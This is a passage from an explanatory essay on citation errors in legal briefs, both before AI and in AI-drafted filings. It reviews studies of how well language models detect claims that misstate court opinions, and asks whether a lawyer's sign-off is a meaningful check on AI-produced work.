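| Misspelled case name | 7 | "Fuentes v. Shervin" for *Fuentes v. Shevin* |
| Wrong volume number | 3 | 624 F.3d for 642 F.3d |
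| Inaccurate quotation | 5 | "vesting authority" for "vesting of authority" |
| Wrong pincite | 2 | page 67 for page 68 |

Most of these are copying errors that change nothing about the law. One of the five quotations has "so theoretical and broad" where the source has "so abstract and sweeping." That looks more like one of the synonym swaps the researchers planted than a lawyer's slip, although they list it as an original error. By contrast, the false quotations in AI-drafted briefs are often whole sentences that no court wrote.

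None of the 17 errors is an invented case. The researchers set aside 22 more passages as too doubtful to count as errors. Three of those were citations that the researchers could not find on Westlaw, but they were not confident that the citations were fake.

The excerpts contained at most 4,499 citations, so these slips affected at least 0.4% of them. The true rate is probably higher, because the team reviewed only passages that the GPT-5 system had flagged for a nonexistent case, a mismatched name or a false quotation, and not claims it had flagged as unsupported. Some of the "false alarms" in that last group may have been real exaggerations by lawyers. If so, the checker is somewhat more accurate than its score indicates, because the old briefs contained somewhat more errors than was assumed for the test.

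There seems to be no good estimate of how often lawyers misrepresented cases before AI, which makes it hard to tell how many current misrepresentations are due to AI. In *Gittemeier v. Liberty Mutual*, an insurer's lawyers filed a motion with wrong names, dates, courts and Westlaw numbers. They blamed typing errors and poor eyesight, which the judge did not believe. The court later accepted a technical audit suggesting that the errors had a human source, according to Charlotin, whose database still lists the AI tool as "Implied." If people can make errors that look that much like a chatbot's, lawyers may have produced some of the misrepresentations in the database without AI.

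### Can software tell whether a case supports a claim?

Misrepresentation is a less serious problem for reviewers if someone reading the cited opinion can usually detect it. Demir and Canbaz (2026) tested language models on that task in *When Citations Mislead?*, using explanatory parentheticals, the short notes lawyers put after a citation to explain what the case decided.

The researchers had a model write 849 accurate claims about 85 recent decisions of New York's highest court, imitating parentheticals from real briefs. The model then used the full opinions to write 1,698 claims that a decision contradicts ("refuted") and 849 that it neither supports nor contradicts ("not found"), for a total of 3,396 claims. Seven models each received a full opinion and one claim, and had to choose among the three labels.

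| How the claim was made false | Label | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Changing a condition, such as "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of" | Refuted | 97% |
| Reversing the outcome | Refuted | 96% |
| Swapping in another name or statute from the same opinion | Refuted | 91% |
| Attributing the majority's view to a dissent, or the reverse | Refuted | 86% |
| Adding a plausible detail, such as the length of a sentence | Not found | 81% |
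| Claiming the court declined to address an argument that the opinion never discusses | Not found | 80% |
| Mentioning a relevant precedent that the opinion never cites | Not found | 72% |

Overall accuracy ranged from 81% for Llama 3.3 70B to 97% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash. On average, the models accepted 4.3% of the refuted claims as supported, compared with 15.4% of the not-found claims. Llama accepted almost half of the not-found claims. A reader can reject a refuted claim by pointing to the sentence that contradicts it, but to reject a not-found claim, the reader must be confident that the fact appears nowhere in the opinion.

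The models wrongly rejected only 2.2% of the accurate claims. If 50 of 1,000 claims in ordinary briefs were false, in the same mix as in this test, an average model would catch 46 and raise about 21 false alarms. The GPT-5 system in the Princeton test would raise hundreds of false alarms at a similar error rate. But that system had to find the opinions itself, and it judged real lawyers' descriptions, which can be loose. Demir and Canbaz gave the models the right opinion and used accurate claims written directly from it.

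The results may also be too favorable because Gemini 3 Flash, the top scorer, had extracted the sample parentheticals and may have written the claims. No lawyers took the test, so it can't show whether people would do better or worse.

Demir's separate experiment in *Commit or Abstain?* shows how much models depend on having the source. Each question gave a passage that cited a case, but not the cited opinion, and asked which of several holdings the case stood for. In 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case and made "none of these" the correct answer. On those questions, the six ordinary language models chose a holding 38% to 86% of the time. The most cautious specialized model did so 30% of the time, but it also answered "none" on 26% of the questions that contained the right holding.

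Reading an opinion does not always settle whether it supports a claim, so some disagreements do not mean that a reviewer missed an error. Demir and Canbaz examined the 27 claims on which at least six of the seven models failed. One claim said an appeal involved a driver who left the scene of a personal injury accident. The opinion gave only the section number of the traffic law, so the researchers labeled the description "not found," although they agree that it is legally accurate. Many lawyers would probably accept it. In the Princeton test, experts also found a few of the planted misrepresentations borderline.

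### What does this imply about expert approval?

James Bryan Williams, who works at a New York appeals court and the University at Buffalo, is skeptical of human review as a safeguard. In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams argues that reviewers can spot an invented citation but will struggle to detect a misinterpretation or an omission. A signature on a filing certifies that someone accepts responsibility for it, but does not show that the review caught its errors.

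One can take Williams's argument a step further. If professionals miss an error that takes a minute to find and can ruin their reputation, their approval should count for even less when the work takes hours to check. No study has tested that inference, and there are at least four replies to it.

**The lawyers in the record may be a small minority.** Ruohonen made a version of this point in Social Science Space, and court records can't confirm or refute it. Scans of scientific papers avoid part of the problem because they don't depend on anyone getting caught. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) found nonexistent references across many scientific fields, so the problem is not confined to lawyers. Rates were higher in subfields where authors appeared to use language models more (a correlation of 0.44). But the very low rate the Columbia University team found in biomedical papers is compatible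 with most authors being careful. Neither study shows what share of the people who used AI checked its references.

Lawyers may miss errors because they lack the incentive to check, not the ability. For invented cases, this is almost certainly right, because any lawyer can search for a citation. Pfefferkorn attributes the lack of checking to heavy caseloads, unreliable colleagues and thin support in small practices. This explanation defends lawyers' competence but gives little reason to trust their approval. If these pressures stop lawyers from checking that a case exists, they have even more reason not to check that it supports the claim it is cited for, since that takes longer and courts are less likely to notice the omission. Their approval would deserve more trust if a client paid for the checking or an opponent was sure to look.

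It is still unclear whether lawyers also lack the ability to spot these errors. A test brief that cited a real case but misrepresented it, instead of citing an invented one, would help show whether they do. Lawyers who never opened the case would have failed to check, while those who read the relevant page and left the error in would have been unable to spot it. The closest existing evidence comes from Alimardani, who missed errors in student work until he compared every claim with its source.

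Opponents and appeals courts did catch these errors. Some opponents check more than whether a case exists. In *Mattson v. Rosebud Electric Cooperative*, a South Dakota case in the November sample, the defendants identified invented quotations as well as invented cases. This protection depends on having a capable opponent. In *Cojom v. Roblen*, a federal court in Connecticut fined a lawyer $500 for three invented cases and noted that the other side had no lawyer to point them out. The court had to investigate them itself. Much expert work outside court, such as a memo to a client, has no opponent at all. We also can't tell from the errors opponents caught how many they missed, and they probably missed a larger share of the subtle ones.

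Better procedures may stop lawyers from skipping verification, but a written policy is not enough. Williams describes *Withers v. City of Aberdeen*, a 2026 Mississippi case in which a lawyer filed hallucinated material even though the firm's policy required independent verification of AI output. Pfefferkorn proposes that every court require lawyers to declare that they understand AI's fallibility, but predicts that some will sign and still file a tainted brief.

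A firm could instead extend Judge Wingate's printing rule to checking whether each citation supports its claim, by requiring the drafter to attach the passage relied on. A second reader, or software, could then compare two short texts, the claim and the passage. The models in Demir and Canbaz's test did well on a similar task, although a passage taken out of context can still mislead.

Attaching passages would not reveal a controlling case missing from the draft. Williams cites a New York judge who considers such omissions a major problem with AI-generated filings, which may leave out binding decisions of the state's appeals courts.
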